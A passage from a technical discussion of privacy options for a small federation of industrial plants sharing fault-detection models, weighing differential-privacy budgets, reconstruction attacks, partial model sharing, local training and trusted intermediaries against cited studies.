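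In *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics*, Kerkouche and colleagues tested the largest unit of protection, with each German county training on its own case counts and the guarantee covering everything a county contributed. An epsilon of 2 gave useful forecasts for March 2022, but the average error was 69% at an epsilon of 1 and almost 2,000% at 0.5. The result at an epsilon of 2 is encouraging for a large association. With five clients instead of 400, all taking part in every round, the noise on the average would be 80 times larger.

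The same researchers tried their method on simulated data for 10,786 smaller communities, where extra noise did not make the forecasts worse. They treated this as a warning sign and did not present the scores as evidence, because the simulated series contained many zeros and may already have been so noisy that more noise made no difference. A plant should be just as wary of a vendor who reports that noise did not reduce accuracy.

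Riya and colleagues, in *IntraShuffler*, are the only researchers in the table who attacked their own system. Each household added noise to its update before sending it. The server knew how much noise each household had added, so it could train one program to remove some of the noise and another to sort households into groups, such as those active by day or by night. The server identified the correct group 41% of the time for households with an epsilon of at most 1, 63% for those between 1 and 4, and 81% for those above 4.

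The server could also match updates from the same household across rounds, with 76% accuracy after removing noise. In a small federation, the operator would not need to do this matching, because it knows which plant sent each update. It could average a plant's updates over many rounds, which would reduce the noise but preserve the plant's regular patterns.

Liu and colleagues also point out that trying several training settings on private data to find the best ones adds to the privacy loss, which they did not count in their comparisons. A few plants with no similar public data to test settings on would have to add more noise or accept a larger epsilon to account for this loss.

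### Accepting a weaker guarantee and testing it

A small group could choose a larger epsilon or a smaller unit, then attack its own updates to see what leaks. Noor (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested such attacks with five clients, image data and a server that had altered the model. The reconstructed images became clearly worse only at very high noise levels, which also made it hard to keep the model accurate. In one of the runs with 64 images per client, epsilon was 831,000. An epsilon that large gives no meaningful formal guarantee, though the training still clipped gradients and added noise.

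Attack tests are more useful for rejecting a privacy setting than for approving one. If the vendor's engineers can reconstruct a bearing fault from an update, the setting is too weak, but their failure to do so doesn't prove it is strong enough, because a better attack might succeed later.

Larger batches are an easy way to add protection. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* that, under certain smoothness conditions, when a batch has more readings than the model has parameters, several different batches produce exactly the same update. A model with 24,000 parameters would need a batch of 11 records, each with 2,400 vibration readings. ENN's fault model, with 29 million parameters, would need more than 12,000 such records, far more than a plant with 50 labelled faults has.

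The proof does not show that the lookalikes differ enough from the real batch to protect it. Zhang and colleagues say that an attacker may still reconstruct the data approximately, and that other information could single out the right batch. If the attacker is a pump maker with its own recordings of worn bearings, an approximate reconstruction may be enough.

### Sharing less of the model

Plants can also keep part of the model on site. Chen and Zhu split each client's forecasting model into a component that all clients share and a correction specific to that client. Clients send noisy gradients only for the shared component and compute their corrections locally. In their analysis, this beats training alone if the privacy noise is moderate, the corrections are small and the pooled data are plentiful. It may not beat training alone if the privacy requirement is strict or the plants are very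 different.

Sharing fewer parameters reduces the total noise, though not the noise on each parameter. If the shared part has 10,000 parameters instead of a million, the length of the noise vector falls by a factor of ten. A smaller update also gives an attacker fewer numbers to combine when testing whether a record was in the training data.

Privacy also depends on which layers each plant keeps to itself. The gradients of a fully connected first layer can expose the readings by simple division, and those of the last layer can expose the diagnosis. Keeping both layers private would prevent the easiest attacks, but the middle layers would still carry some information about the data, and each plant would have to train its own first and last layers on its own few faults. The plants would still have no formal guarantee unless they added noise to what they share.

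### Training alone

A guarantee that covers a whole plant requires adding noise to a shared model, but a model that never leaves the site needs none. The shared model therefore has to outperform a noise-free local one while carrying enough noise to hide any one plant's contribution, which is very hard with only five plants. In *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025), a federated model with heavy noise had a loss 8% higher than models trained separately. That experiment used share prices, and its noise level was chosen to show the damage, so it illustrates the risk but does not measure how much worse a plant's model would perform.

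Liu and colleagues reached a result more favourable to cooperation because they compared models that all had noise added. When each institution must protect individual records even in its own model, averaging the models cancels some of the noise. With five equal plants, independent noise shrinks by a factor of about 2.2. On a dataset from road sensors that classify passing vehicles, federated averaging could beat local training under such noise, although local training was better without it. The comparison applies to a plant that plans to sell or publish its local model, but not to one that keeps the model in its own control room.

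Training alone is also more attractive to plants with plenty of data. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) explains that more records per client reduce the effect of the noise, but also reduce the benefit of joining. A plant with 50 labelled faults therefore needs partners much more than one with thousands, but is less able to tolerate the noise.

### Using a trusted intermediary

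The remaining option is to trust an intermediary under a written contract. The plants could pay a testing institute or their trade association to combine the updates and give the equipment vendor only the result. The intermediary should have no commercial interest in how the plants run, and the contract should require it to delete each update after use, keep logs that the plants can audit, and pay damages if it leaks anything. Only the intermediary would then see individual updates, and it could add noise once to the sum, instead of every plant adding the full amount.

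*IntraShuffler* relies on a trusted intermediary, which groups clients with similar epsilons and shuffles each parameter's values within a group before passing them to the server. The server can still compute the totals, but no longer has any client's complete update. This cut the attack's success to between 32% and 36% at every level of epsilon, which Riya and colleagues call near random. They also warn that the method fails with few clients and varied epsilons. In the worst case, every client is alone in its group, leaving nothing to shuffle. Five plants would have to agree on one epsilon. Since they would already trust the intermediary, it might as well add up the updates and send only the total.

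An intermediary does not protect the plants from each other if all of them receive the finished model. The intermediary could keep the model and answer queries instead, but every plant would then have to send it fresh readings each day, which many joined a federation to avoid. If the model must run on site, the contract also has to forbid members from probing it for one another's data. A plant could rarely detect a violation, so it should join only if it would accept its partners learning roughly how it operates.
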